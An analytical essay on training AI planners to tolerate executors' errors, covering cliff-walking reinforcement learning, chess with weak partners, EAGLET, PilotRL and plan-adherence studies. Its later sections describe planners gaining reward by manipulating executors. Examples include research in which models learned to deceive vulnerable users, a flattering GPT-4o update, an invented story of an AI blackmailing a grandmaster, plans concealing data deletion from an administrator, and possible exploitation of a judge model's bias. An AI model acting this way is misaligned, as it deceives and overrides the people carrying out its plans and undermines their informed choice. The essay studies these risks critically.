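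The car parts retailer randomly chose the stores in which merchants could override the tool, so it could estimate what their overrides were worth without knowing the reason for each one. A developer who wants to know both why executors depart from a plan and whether departing helps needs the explanations as well as random assignment.

Classifying every departure may not be necessary. Plan A is better than Plan B if the executor makes errors at fewer than about 3.5% of steps. If the log shows departures at 5% of steps, A is better as long as fewer than about 70% of them are errors and the rest do no harm. Suppose interviews about a random sample of 100 departures find that 60% were errors. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the evidence favours A, though only narrowly at the upper end of the range.

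## Training planners on the results of imperfect executors

A planner can adapt to an executor's errors through *reinforcement learning*, without anyone classifying the errors first. The developer has an executor try each plan and rewards the planner according to the result. Plans that a single error would ruin get lower rewards on average, so the planner writes fewer of them. However, a higher reward doesn't show why the new plans do better.

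### Walking along a cliff

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* has a well-known example in which a walker must cross a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each move earns −1, but stepping onto the cliff earns −100 and returns the walker to the start. The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down again, earning −13 in total. A route along the top row earns −17.

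The walker is a program that explores by picking one of the four directions at random on 10% of its moves. A quarter of those random moves go down, so the walker has a 2.5% chance of falling on each move from a square beside the cliff. These random moves represent execution errors.

Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms for learning the route. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward the walker will collect if it makes move a from square s and then carries on. After each move, the algorithm shifts the old estimate part of the way towards a target. The algorithms differ only in the target:

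Q-learning: target = reward + value of the *best* move from the next square

Sarsa: target = reward + value of the move the walker *actually makes* from the next square

Suppose the walker moves right along the edge to a square five moves from the goal, then randomly steps down and falls. Q-learning's target for the move to the right is −1 − 5 = −6, because it uses the value of the best move from the new square, which leads toward the goal. The fall lowers only the value of stepping down, which the walker would never choose on purpose. Sarsa's target uses the value of the move the walker actually took next. That move was the fall, which has a reward of −100 and sends the walker back to the start, at least 13 moves from the goal. The target for the move to the right is therefore −114 or lower, so Sarsa lowers the value of that move even though it is on the shortest route.

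This happens on only 2.5% of visits to the square, so it lowers the average by about 0.025 × (113 − 5), or 2.7 points. But there are ten such squares, and each estimate feeds into the one before it, so the losses add up along the edge. About 22% of attempts to walk past all ten end in a fall. The detour adds only four moves. Sarsa therefore learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid, while Q-learning learns the path along the edge.

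In Sutton and Barto's plot of rewards during learning, Sarsa earns roughly −25 per walk and Q-learning roughly −50, although Q-learning has found the path with the higher ideal value. Sarsa's path has the higher executor-relative value. Its walker stumbles as often as before, but a stumble in the upper rows usually wastes only a move or two. The detour takes four extra moves, so it would be worse for a walker that never stumbled. Sutton and Barto add that both algorithms would settle on the shortest path if the random moves gradually became rarer.

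### Chess with a weak partner

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied chess engines that have to cope with a weaker partner's errors. Each team had a strong engine and a weak one. Before every move, a fair coin decided which of the two would play it, and they could not consult. The weak engine on both teams was a version of Maia trained to imitate human players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The strong engine on the opposing team was Leela, an open-source program that plays better than any human.

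An attack that needs five exact moves in a row is a poor choice under these rules, because Maia will play at least one of those moves 31 times out of 32. The strong engine needs to reach positions that a weak player can handle. The doctor who started a new treatment and then fell back on old habits had the same problem.

Hamade and colleagues built three agents to replace Leela as the strong partner. The *tree* agent searches through future positions using only Maia's predictions and evaluations, so it explores the lines a player like Maia would follow. The *expector* considers the four ways the next two coin flips could fall, simulates the move of whichever engine would play, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. The *attuned* agent is Leela trained further on games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

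| Strong partner | Score against Leela's team, both with Maia | Score alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia itself | 7.5% | 0% |

All three agents beat Leela's team, although Leela beat each of them decisively in ordinary chess. Playing more like the partner can't fully explain these wins, since Maia plays as much like the partner as an engine can and scored only 7.5%.

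The expector's own moves gave away an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. But the expector's weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 lost by Leela's weak partner.

That difference has two parts. The expector could help its own partner by leaving it positions that were easier to play, or trick the opposing Maia by setting problems it was likely to get wrong. Hamade and colleagues built one version of the expector that only helped, which scored 57.0%, and another that only tricked, which scored 62.5%. They suspect tricking is easier because the opponent always moves next, before the partner does. A planner that writes for a client usually has no opponent to trick, so the 57.0% is the better guide to what it can gain by allowing for its executor's errors.

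The agents were also fitted to one kind of weak player. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened version of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, the expector and attuned agents designed for Maia each scored 44%, worse than Leela would have done. An expector designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55% with it, but only 43.5% with Maia. The two weak engines are about equally strong but play differently, so designing a good agent for one of them took more than knowing how often it errs.

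Smaller differences between the actual partner and the one the expector planned for did less damage. The researchers paired the expector with models of 23 individual human players but had it plan for a generic Maia of similar rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it won by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23 models. No humans played in any of these experiments.

### A planner trained on a novice and an expert

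In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write plans for other language models. (This is Shuzheng Si, not the Si who studied research ideas.) In the first of the two stages of their method, EAGLET, an advanced model turns records of solved tasks into general plans, and the researchers discard any plan that makes either of two test executors perform worse. The planner, a small model (Llama-3.1-8B), then learns to imitate the remaining plans.

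Reinforcement learning follows. For each task the planner writes eight plans, and the same two executors try them. The novice is Llama-3.1-8B as its developers released it. The expert is the same model after extensive training on the tasks. Both are frozen, meaning that training changes the planner but never the executors. Each executor also attempts the task without a plan, and the reward depends on the comparison:

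R = (1 + α)ⁿ⁻ᵐ if the executor completes more of the task with the plan than without it, and 0 otherwise

Here n is the number of steps the executor took without the plan, m is the number it took with the plan, and α is 0.2. The planner's total reward is R for the expert, plus R for the novice, plus 1 if the plan is in the required format.

Suppose the novice fails after 30 steps on its own but succeeds in 25 with the plan. The novice's part of the reward is then 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. If it succeeds in 16 steps, its part is 1.2¹⁴, or about 12.8. If an executor would have completed the task without the plan, its part of the reward is zero, however much time the plan saves.

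The second-stage formula rewards a plan for helping both executors but does not require it to. A plan that helps both succeed in 25 steps scores about 5, apart from the format point. A plan that helps the novice succeed in 16 steps but makes the expert fail scores 12.8, because the formula treats harm to an executor the same as no effect. The first-stage filter, by contrast, removed harmful plans.

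Si and colleagues tested the planner on simulated household chores (ALFWorld), school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). These are average scores out of 100:

| Executor | Without a plan | With EAGLET's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the novice | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| The trained expert | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 |

Neither of the test executors, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, was used to train the planner, so it had not simply learned their quirks. GPT-5 also needed fewer steps, averaging 9.4 instead of 11.4 across the household and science tasks. The gain was smaller for more capable executors, as one would expect if much of a plan's value comes from preventing errors that strong executors rarely make. But strong executors also have less room to improve, so the pattern is weak evidence for that explanation.

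To find out what each part of the method contributed, Si and colleagues trained other versions of the planner and gave their plans to GPT-4.1 on the household tasks.

| Source of the plan | Score |
|---|---|
| No plan | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 plans for itself | 79.5 |
| EAGLET with imitation only | 79.6 |
| Reward from the expert only | 80.0 |
| Novice's completion rate as the reward | 81.5 |
| Reward from the novice only | 82.7 |
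| Reward from both | 84.0 |

Si and colleagues' case for using two executors is suggestive at best. With both executors the score was 84.0, and with the novice alone it was 82.7. The difference of 1.3 points is about four of the 274 household tasks, and they report no margins of error. Another version with one fewer executor scored 81.5, but it also dropped the comparison with an unaided attempt and the bonus for speed, so the lower score can't be attributed to the missing executor alone. Adding a third executor of intermediate skill reduced the score from 84.0 to 83.4.

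The choice of a single executor seems to have mattered more. Training on the expert alone gave 80.0, hardly better than imitation. The expert usually succeeded without help, and therefore few plans could earn a reward from it. If the difference between 80.0 and 82.7 is real, a planner learns more from an executor that often fails, even when the planner will later write plans for a capable one.

In one sample task, GPT-4.1 had to put a hot cup in a cabinet. A plan from MPO, an earlier planner, called for taking a cup from the fridge, which held only a mug. GPT-4.1 heated the mug, put it away, declared the task finished and did nothing useful until it ran out of steps. EAGLET's plan called for looking for a cup on the countertops and then in the sinks, and confirming at the end that the task was complete. With this plan, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 16 steps.

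Si and colleagues credit this plan with ensuring that GPT-4.1 identified the right object. In their transcript, however, GPT-4.1 again took a mug, heated it and put it in a cabinet. The simulator didn't end the task, so GPT-4.1 went to the sink, found two cups and started again with one of them. The plan did not prevent the error. Its final instruction may have encouraged the recovery, but some of the success was luck.

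### Improving the executor instead

Training a planner to work around an imperfect executor does not fix the executor's flaws, so a developer who can change the executor may do better to improve it instead. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a single model as both planner and executor, and trained it to follow plans before training it to write them.

In the first stage, another model, DeepSeek-V3, supplies the plans. The trainee earns reward for using the right format, completing the task and following the plan. DeepSeek-V3 scores each action 2 if it fully complies with the plan, 1 if it partly complies and 0 if it doesn't comply. The second stage rewards the quality of the trainee's own plans. DeepSeek-V3 rates each plan from 1 to 5 on whether it would achieve the aim, whether the executor can follow it and whether its format is consistent. The third stage rewards only format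 and the final result. The planner also revises the rest of the plan after every step, so it can respond when the executor has gone off course.

Three small models trained this way averaged 69.6 on six sets of tasks. Training planning first and plan-following second gave an average of 68.5, and applying all the rewards at once gave 67.3, so the order apparently makes a small difference. Training a separate planner and executor gave 65.7, but that version also skipped the final stage of joint training, so the comparison doesn't show that separation itself lowered the score.

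DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the tasks during training and judged the final results. If it has a systematic bias, for instance towards tidy, confident transcripts, the training would have taught the models to exploit that bias, and the test would not have revealed this. Part of the measured gain could therefore come from exploiting the bias.

If the three parts of the first-stage reward count equally, the reward for adherence also leaves the executor with no more incentive to correct a bad plan than to follow it. An executor that follows a bad plan faithfully and fails scores the same as one that ignores the plan and completes the task efficiently. The first gets full marks for format and adherence, and the second for format and completion. Over a whole training run, the plans are presumably good often enough for this to matter little.

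Without such training, language models often depart from plans, including ones they wrote themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models declare plans, then gave each plan to a general-purpose executor that ran on the same model and chose one action at a time. A run counted as keeping the plan's structure if it included every checkable step in the declared order, even with extra actions in between. The summary figure was 22–45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks, although one model kept the structure in only 12% of its runs on software repairs. On the fourth benchmark, which used website tasks, the range was 42–68%.

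The models were much less likely to keep the structure of longer plans. On the household tasks, they kept it for 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. These figures are rough, because two people who checked 100 of the runs agreed only modestly with each other and with the automatic check. Some departures from a plan are also not errors, such as when an executor skips the microwave because the cup is already hot.

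Oota and colleagues then built executors whose control program enforces a particular kind of plan, without training any model. With one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success on the household tasks rose from 0.48 to 0.92. This appears to strongly support fixing the executor, though the results for the separate executors make it less clear what caused the gain.

| How DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out its plan | Success on household tasks |
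|---|---|
| General-purpose executor, no plan | 0.44 |
| General-purpose executor, given the plan | 0.48 |
| Follows a fixed plan without revising it | 0.56 |
| Revises the remaining plan after each step | 0.63 |
| Divides the task into subgoals for separate workers | 0.84 |
| Carries out several plans and keeps the best run | 0.92 |

Following a fixed plan more strictly added only 0.08 for one model and 0.01 for another, Qwen3.6. Most of the improvement came from replanning, dividing up the work and making several attempts. The top executor benefits from keeping its best run, which doesn't help someone who has to get the job right the first time. But it still beat three independent attempts by the general-purpose executor by 0.12 to 0.38, depending on the model, so repetition doesn't explain all of its advantage.

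Whether to work on the planner or the executor also depends on which is weaker. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built PEAR, a benchmark for systems that divide work between a planning model and an executing model. They found that a weak planner reduced success on ordinary tasks more than a weak executor did. This is consistent with Oota and colleagues, who kept the model fixed and changed the procedure around it, whereas PEAR compares stronger and weaker models in each role. Even a capable model can fail to follow a good plan if nothing in the procedure reminds it of the plan.

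### Whether the gains are legitimate improvements

A planner's reward can rise for reasons that have little to do with planning well. A gain is legitimate if the new plans better serve the original aim for the executors who will actually use them, without taking decisions away from those executors. Better steps can meet this test, whether they achieve more when executed perfectly or lose less when an executor makes a mistake. A higher score might also have four other causes.

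*Clearer wording* makes the same steps easier to understand. This helps the executor, but an editor could have made the same change, and it doesn't show that the planner has learned anything about the task. *Lower ambition* means that the plan aims at less, which makes it easier to carry out. *Fitting to one executor* produces plans that work because of that executor's peculiarities. This is fine if no other executor will use them, but misleading if someone then advertises the planner as better in general. *Greater influence* means that the executor follows more of the plan, including when it has good reason not to.

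| Possible source of the gain | Cliff walking | Chess | EAGLET | PilotRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | Ruled out | Ruled out | Open | Open |
| Lower ambition | Ruled out | Ruled out | Mostly ruled out | Open |
| Fitting to one executor | Present | Present | Mostly ruled out | Open |
| Greater influence | Ruled out | Present | Open | Trained for directly |

Cliff walking is the clearest case. The goal stays the same, and there is no separate executor to instruct or influence. Sarsa's path is better because it runs through different squares. Although the path is fitted to a walker that moves at random 10% of the time, that same walker has to follow it.

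In chess, the partners exchange no words and the rules of winning stay the same, so neither wording nor ambition can explain the scores. The results with the weakened Stockfish show a good deal of fitting. The agents influence the weak players only through the positions they leave on the board, and Maia can still play any legal move. Helping a partner this way passes the test. The larger gain from tricking an opponent passes only because making the other side's task harder is part of the aim in chess.

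EAGLET's plans helped executors that were not used in its training. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, comes from a different developer, and its score on household tasks rose from 73.4 to 83.9. Most of the gain is therefore unlikely to come from fitting plans to the training executors. It is also unlikely to come from making plans less ambitious. The household tasks give no partial credit, and on the science and shopping tasks, which do, the share that GPT-4.1 finished completely rose from 69.8% to 76.4%.

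It is harder to tell whether EAGLET's advantage comes from better steps or clearer wording. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare EAGLET's plans with its own, and it judged EAGLET's more correct, easier to follow and more consistently formatted. But such judgements may be a poor guide to whether a plan succeeds. When Oota and colleagues had a model grade plans for the household tasks, the grades barely correlated with success (at most 0.18). A better experiment would be to have one model rewrite both sets of plans in the same style, then measure how much of EAGLET's advantage remained. The hot cup example suggests better steps, since a plan to search several places differs in substance from one that assumes a cup is in the fridge, but it is a single example that the researchers chose.

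PilotRL's results are the hardest to interpret. The models improved on two sets of tasks that were not in their training, so they had not merely memorised solutions. But the planner and executor are one model, so the results can't show whether its plans would help a different executor. A model also judged success, so some runs may have passed while achieving less. The first stage directly rewards greater influence, so that influence is an intended result of the training.

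The matched executors that Oota and colleagues built also work partly by influencing the model, because their programs control when it moves to the next step. The benchmarks set fixed goals, so the gains can't come from aiming lower. The gains appeared with all three models, which counts against the explanation that they come from fitting to one model. The study doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the executors used different plans. PEAR compares existing models rather than training new planners, so it can't separate any of these explanations.

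None of the studies tests whether an executor that receives a trained planner's plans still departs from them when it should. EAGLET's executors read that the plan "may be helpful", which leaves them free to ignore it, but Si and colleagues did not measure how often they did. Researchers could test this by planting a wrong step in some plans. If executors followed wrong steps from the trained planner more often than equally wrong steps from an untrained one, part of the gain from training would have come from the planner's greater influence over executors.

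## Where tolerance of error becomes control over the executor

A planner can get better results from a fallible executor by making her errors less damaging, as Plan B does by spending 30 on spare materials, or by making her depart from the plan less often. Clear wording, large print and easier steps all make departures rarer, and hardly anyone would object to them. But flattery, concealment and pressure can also make departures rarer, and they may give a plan *control over the executor*, meaning the power to settle what she does, or to make her choice irrelevant, without her informed agreement.

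A score based on results doesn't distinguish between these methods. Suppose an executor departs from the plan at 5% of steps, 3% by mistake and 2% because she thinks the step is wrong and refuses to do it. Either kind of departure ruins Plan A and counts as one wrong step under Plan B.

| What the planner does | Departures per step | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps Plan A | 5% | 59.9 |
| Switches to Plan B | 5% | 69.2 |
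| Keeps Plan A and removes every refusal | 3% | 73.7 |
| Keeps Plan A and removes every error | 2% | 81.7 |

A planner that persuaded the executor never to refuse a step would score higher than one that wrote a plan more tolerant of error, even though the executor would then be carrying out steps she thought were wrong.

### Why higher adherence pays

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, an executor who departs from the recommendation falls back on her habit. They show in Proposition 4.3 that if the planner chooses the best recommendation for each level of adherence, the expected return never falls as adherence rises.

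The proof relies on the planner's ability to reproduce the effect of lower adherence. If an executor's adherence rises from 60% to 80%, the planner can recommend the old plan with probability 75% and the executor's own habit with probability 25% at each step. She then follows the old plan with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and her habit the rest of the time, as before. Since the planner can always reproduce the old return, the best recommendation at 80% must be at least as good as the best one at 60%. The best recommendation is also never worse than giving no advice, because an executor with zero adherence follows her habit, as she would without advice.

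The result depends on the planner choosing the plan again each time adherence changes. If the plan stays the same, higher adherence can lower the return. In the five-state example with the doctor, the original recommendation returns 0.415 at 10% adherence but 0.28 at 40%, because she switches partway more often. A planner who chose again would recommend her habit at every level up to 90%, for a return of 0.50, and the new treatment above that, for a return of about 0.52 at 95% adherence and 0.55 at 100%.

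The proposition also holds in the version where the doctor's departures from flawed recommendations helped. A planner who knew that State 5 was the best state to end up in would recommend going there, and the return would rise from 0.90 at 50% adherence to 1.05 at 100%.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conclude that it is "always beneficial to try to increase the compliance of the decision maker", which is a little too strong. Greater compliance never lowers the return, but it may not raise it either, and in the doctor's case nothing changes until adherence passes 90%. They also prove that wherever the executor's habit already achieves the best possible value, the planner can secure that value at any adherence by recommending the habit, so greater influence adds nothing there. The conclusion also assumes that the planner's model of the task is correct and that raising adherence has no drawbacks.

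In the paper's main model, adherence is fixed whatever the recommendation, although an extension lets it depend on the recommended action. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call adherence and habit "uncontrolled inputs" and say they do not aim to raise adherence for its own sake. They contrast their approach with work by Shani and colleagues on learning programs that make some exploratory moves at random, as the cliff walker did. The designer of such a program can adjust how often it explores, whereas a planner usually cannot adjust how often a doctor ignores advice.

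However, an AI system that writes its plans in words may well affect adherence by how it phrases them. If so, the proposition gives a planner that maximises its expected return a reason to raise adherence by any means it has. This is an inference from the paper, not a result in it. The incentive is worrying because every kind of departure lowers adherence, so the planner gains as much from preventing a refusal as from preventing a slip that would have done the same damage.

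Raising adherence can still be good for the executor. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mention a study in which Dietvorst and colleagues reduced people's aversion to algorithms by giving them some control over the output, so adherence and the executor's power can rise together. They also describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision maker learns how accurate a machine is only when she acts, for example by taking a biopsy. Even a rational doctor may then never learn that the machine is reliable, and may keep overruling it. Respecting all her refusals would deny her results she wants.

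### Whether a planner can plan without acting

Drexler proposes that AI systems write plans and people decide what to do with them. This seems to protect people from unwanted influence, since a client who dislikes a plan can reject it. Critics doubt that this separates planning from acting. The issue came up in a late 2021 debate between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, and readers continued discussing it on LessWrong, an online forum.

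Yudkowsky argued that a planner that only considers hypothetical problems is "only one line of outer shell command away from being a Big Scary Thing", meaning that very little added code would make it act on its plans. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* found this unconvincing, writing that a loaded gun is one trigger pull away from killing someone, but only a causal model of the gun explains which ways of handling it are deadly.

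Another commenter argued that separating planning from execution just means that the planner has "humans as part of the initial plan executing hardware". On this view, if an AI system can model people well enough, giving a plan to people differs little from giving it to robots.

The sceptic of this view gave the example of someone who asks an AI system for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible. Step 1 is to convince the operator, with a particular argument, that paperclips are the best thing ever. The operator stops reading and never carries out the plan. The critic replied that a competent planner would have foreseen this. If the argument works on people who read it, the operator doesn't stop, and if it doesn't work, the planner would have proposed something else.

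The sceptic answered that this assumes a particular way of scoring plans. Searching for plans that would produce many paperclips *if implemented* is different from searching for ones that would do so *if shown to people*. Only the second search favours plans that manipulate their readers. The critic accepted the distinction but expected it to disappear in practice. People would correct a planner when they noticed it trying to manipulate them, and this would favour plans whose manipulation they didn't notice.

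These two searches closely match the two values of a plan. A score based on ideal value assumes that the executor does what the plan says, so a planner can't raise it by influencing her. A score based on executor-relative value depends on what she will actually do. Changing from the first score to the second teaches a planner to allow for her errors, but it also lets the planner raise its score by influencing her. The sceptic's defence is therefore sound for a planner whose developers score it by ideal value, and much weaker for planners that learn from executors' results.

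A third commenter, who had once agreed with the sceptic, saw the difficulty as a training problem. Developers who reward any plan that sounds effective may get effective plans that nobody is willing to carry out, but rewarding only plans that look acceptable may teach the planner to manipulate whoever judges them. The sceptic suggested measuring manipulation by predicting whether reading a plan would make the operator more favourable to later plans. That might catch a planner that was building up undeserved trust, but it would also flag a plan that earned trust by being excellent, and it would miss a planner that misled the operator only about the current plan.

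### How far a reader's veto protects her

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post written as a fictionalised conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, discusses the veto more directly. In its example, a system that only answers questions receives a request for a plan to cure cancer. The character based on Wentworth argues that most plans that would work involve acquiring power and resources, usually in ways that conflict with human values. An optimistic researcher might answer that she will inspect the plans and reject the unfriendly ones. According to the post, she may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly, and she may have to read a great many before she finds a good one.

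The replies are stronger together than separately. Suppose one plan in 100 is good, two are harmful but look good, and 97 are obviously bad. A careful reader rejects all 97, but if she then accepts the first plan that looks good, it will be harmful two times in three. Reading more plans doesn't improve those odds. These proportions are invented, and the post gives no evidence about the real ones.

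Ngo objected in the comments that the argument has the same structure whatever the task, and that it clearly fails if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", since chess programs exist and are harmless. He was willing to suppose that it works for "take over the galaxy", but asked why curing cancer should count as dangerous. One commenter proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, is hard but isolated, while founding a billion-dollar company is hard and requires constant interaction with the world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

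No one in the exchange could say exactly where the danger begins, but a task's isolation seems relevant to plans that people carry out. Another commenter, considering an AI system that writes poetry, remarked that humans have to be modelled "and that's where trouble starts". Even an isolated task requires a model of a person if a person carries out the plan. The planner has to predict what she will misread, forget or skip to protect the plan from her mistakes. The same knowledge could help it predict what she will object to, and which wording would keep her from objecting.

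A commenter's chess story shows how protecting a plan from its user could lead to blackmail. The user might have a heart attack or an attack of arrogance, or otherwise spoil the perfect plan, so instead of suggesting a move, the system has the user ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid. The grandmaster infers that the system knows about his affair and will reveal it if he wins, and he tries to lose gracefully. This plan is extremely tolerant of error because the result no longer depends on how well the user plays, but it makes the user deliver a threat without knowing it.

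The story is invented. Ngo replied that highly agentic systems might do such tasks better, but that a system can do them very well without being highly agentic. The engines that Hamade and colleagues built are some evidence for his view. They allowed for a weak partner's errors and won games, but they could only choose legal moves. Much of the danger in the story comes from letting the planner ask for anything a person could do.

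### The path through the executor's choice

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a more precise way to describe what a planner stands to gain from influence. They draw a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects. A planner's two ways of improving its results look like this:

plan → cost of an error → result

plan → executor's choice → result

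The planner has an *instrumental control incentive* over the executor's choice if changing that choice through the plan would affect the planner's reward. More precisely, the incentive exists if the best plan's expected reward would change were the executor to choose as she would have under some different plan, with the best plan's other effects kept the same. This can happen only if the diagram has a path from the plan through her choice to the reward.

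Almost any useful plan meets the condition for an instrumental control incentive. A cake will be worse if the cook follows a bread recipe, so someone whose reward depends on the cake has an instrumental control incentive over what the cook does. That person can act on it harmlessly by giving the cook accurate directions. The incentive therefore shows where manipulation could increase the reward, but isn't a sign of manipulation, and the diagram doesn't distinguish an honest instruction from a misleading one.

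The diagram also helps show a limit of Drexler's safeguard, which scores advice in a way that removes the incentive to win acceptance. A client who accepts a ten-step plan can still depart from it at any step. If developers score the plan by what she will do after accepting it, the incentive to win her acceptance returns at every step. Freezing the executors, as EAGLET's developers did, prevents training from changing them, but each plan can still influence what they do.

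The clearest early evidence on whether training teaches a system to exploit such an incentive concerns ratings rather than plans. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to do so by manipulating and deceiving them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else normally. Additional safety training and filtering by another model helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation only became subtler.

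A milder effect later appeared in a public product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

These cases show that training a model on people's responses can teach it to influence those responses, at least when the response is itself the reward. A planner trained on the results of its plans gets no reward for pleasing an executor who then fails, so flattering her would increase its reward only if it made her follow the plan. The finding about vulnerable users probably applies better to such a planner. If it pressured only the few executors who gave in to pressure, the average executor's experience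 would look normal.

### Four possible boundaries

A developer who wants plans that tolerate errors but don't control people has to decide where one becomes the other. There are at least four places to draw the line:

- **Cost:** a plan may lower the cost of errors but may not act on the executor's choices.
- **Refusals:** a plan may reduce errors but may not reduce refusals.
- **Agreement:** a plan may do anything to which the executor agrees, provided she knows about it.
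- **Stopping:** a plan may do anything that leaves the executor able to stop it.

Six cases help test them. In five, an AI system has written a plan for an office administrator who will move her company's records to a new computer system over a weekend.

The plan may include a checklist for comparing the old and new systems at the end, so that she can copy anything she missed, and a reminder on Saturday to make a backup. It may leave out that the move will permanently delete former staff's messages, because the planner predicts that she would refuse if she knew. It may have her wipe the old server, which can't be undone, on Saturday morning when this could wait until Sunday night. Or it may name a contractor as a second executor, who automatically receives the remaining steps if she refuses to go on.

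The sixth case is real. It is the changed box recommendations at Alibaba's warehouses, which reduced non-adherence by 19.3% and also shortened packing time.

| Case | Cost | Refusals | Agreement | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reminder | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Risk left unmentioned | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
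| Early irreversible step | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on what she accepted | Forbidden |
| Second executor | Allowed | Unclear | Depends on what she accepted | Forbidden |
| Alibaba's changed advice | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |

The cost boundary gives the wrong answer for both the reminder and the contractor. It forbids the reminder, which works only by changing what the administrator does and doesn't make a missing backup less harmful. Yet she can ignore the reminder, and will probably be glad of it. The boundary allows the contractor because she can still refuse as easily as before, and her refusal now does the plan almost no harm, just as a broken part does little harm when there are spare materials. But she can no longer affect whether the move goes ahead, even though she may have refused in order to do exactly that. Making a departure harmless helps the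 executor when the departure is a slip, but may defeat her purpose when it is a refusal.

Drawing the line at refusals gives the right result for the reminder, which prevents a lapse. It doesn't clearly cover the contractor, because he makes refusals ineffective rather than less frequent. A developer could fix this by also forbidding plans to make refusals less effective. Alibaba's advice is a harder case. Packers had deliberately departed from the old advice in at least some cases, for instance because they could see that the goods would fold into a smaller box, so the new advice presumably reduced refusals. But the researchers changed the advice, not the packers. If the new recommendations were closer to the boxes the packers already wanted, the packers had less reason to refuse them.

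A supervisor who threatened to cut the packers' pay might have reduced non-adherence by the same 19.3%, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether the planner or the packers yielded. The shorter packing time is some evidence that the work went better, though fear may also make people pack faster.

A boundary based on whether the executor can stop misses the case of the unmentioned risk, because the administrator can halt the move whenever she likes but doesn't know she has a reason to. It can also be too strict. A patient may agree to an operation that the surgeon can't safely abandon halfway, and someone giving up smoking may hand her cigarettes to a friend and tell him not to return them, whatever she says later. Both people have given up the ability to stop, and they did so for their own purposes.

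That leaves agreement, which gives the most plausible answers in all six cases. If the administrator knows and accepts that wiping the server on Saturday rules out going back, the early step doesn't control her. If she only finds out on Sunday, when stopping would leave the company with no working system, she may continue despite serious doubts. She would also need to know why the step comes so early. If its only purpose is to commit her before she reads the rest, the plan depends on her not understanding it.

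Whether bringing in a second executor overrides the first depends on what the first executor's refusal is meant to decide. A nurse who objects to a procedure may only want to take no part in it, so having a colleague do it respects her choice. But if an administrator's job includes deciding whether records are safe to move, automatically handing the work to a contractor when she refuses takes that decision away from her.

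### Difficulties with relying on agreement

No executor can know everything about a plan. Alibaba's packers may not have known that software was predicting which boxes they would reject, and a rule requiring complete knowledge would forbid the new advice for that reason. A more workable rule requires the executor to know whatever would change her decision. The administrator would have stopped if she had known about the deleted messages, so the plan had to mention them. Few packers would have chosen a different box if they had known how the firm picked the recommended one.

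It is also risky to let the planner obtain the executor's agreement. Agreeing is one of the executor's choices through which a plan leads to its result, and a planner that gains from agreement has an incentive to produce it. The models that Williams and colleagues trained received good ratings from users they had misled. An executor's agreement is better evidence if someone else has explained the plan to her, or if she has seen what people who carried out similar plans thought of them afterwards.

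When the executor is a program, it is unclear what would count as agreement. Developers can train a program to follow plans, as in PilotRL, and could presumably train one to approve of them too. Approval trained in this way would be weak evidence that the plan respects anyone's choices. In most such cases, the agreement that matters is probably that of the people who run the program and are responsible for what it does. A plan that got the program past a limit those people had set would be controlling them, even if the program did not object.

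The stopping boundary has faults as a definition, but it is useful as a check. Finding out what an executor understood and accepted takes interviews, whereas a developer can test whether a plan stops by running it in a simulation. The developer has the executor refuse at a random step and sees whether the remaining steps still go ahead. If they do, someone should be able to say who agreed to that and when.

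Sometimes there is a good reason to override an executor. If police officers refuse to carry out a policy against racist conduct, a Home Secretary might give their duties to other officers so that their refusal no longer matters, and most people would approve. But the minister makes that decision openly and has to defend it to Parliament. A planner that learned from results to avoid relying on executors who refuse could do the same thing without anyone having decided that it should.

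## Ways to reward tolerance of error without rewarding control

A developer who trains a planner on results can change the reward so that it still rewards protecting a plan from errors but doesn't reward putting pressure on the executor. Researchers have proposed several methods that could do this, but most were working on other problems, such as robots that people must be able to switch off, and tested their methods on small simulated tasks, not on planners that write plans for people.

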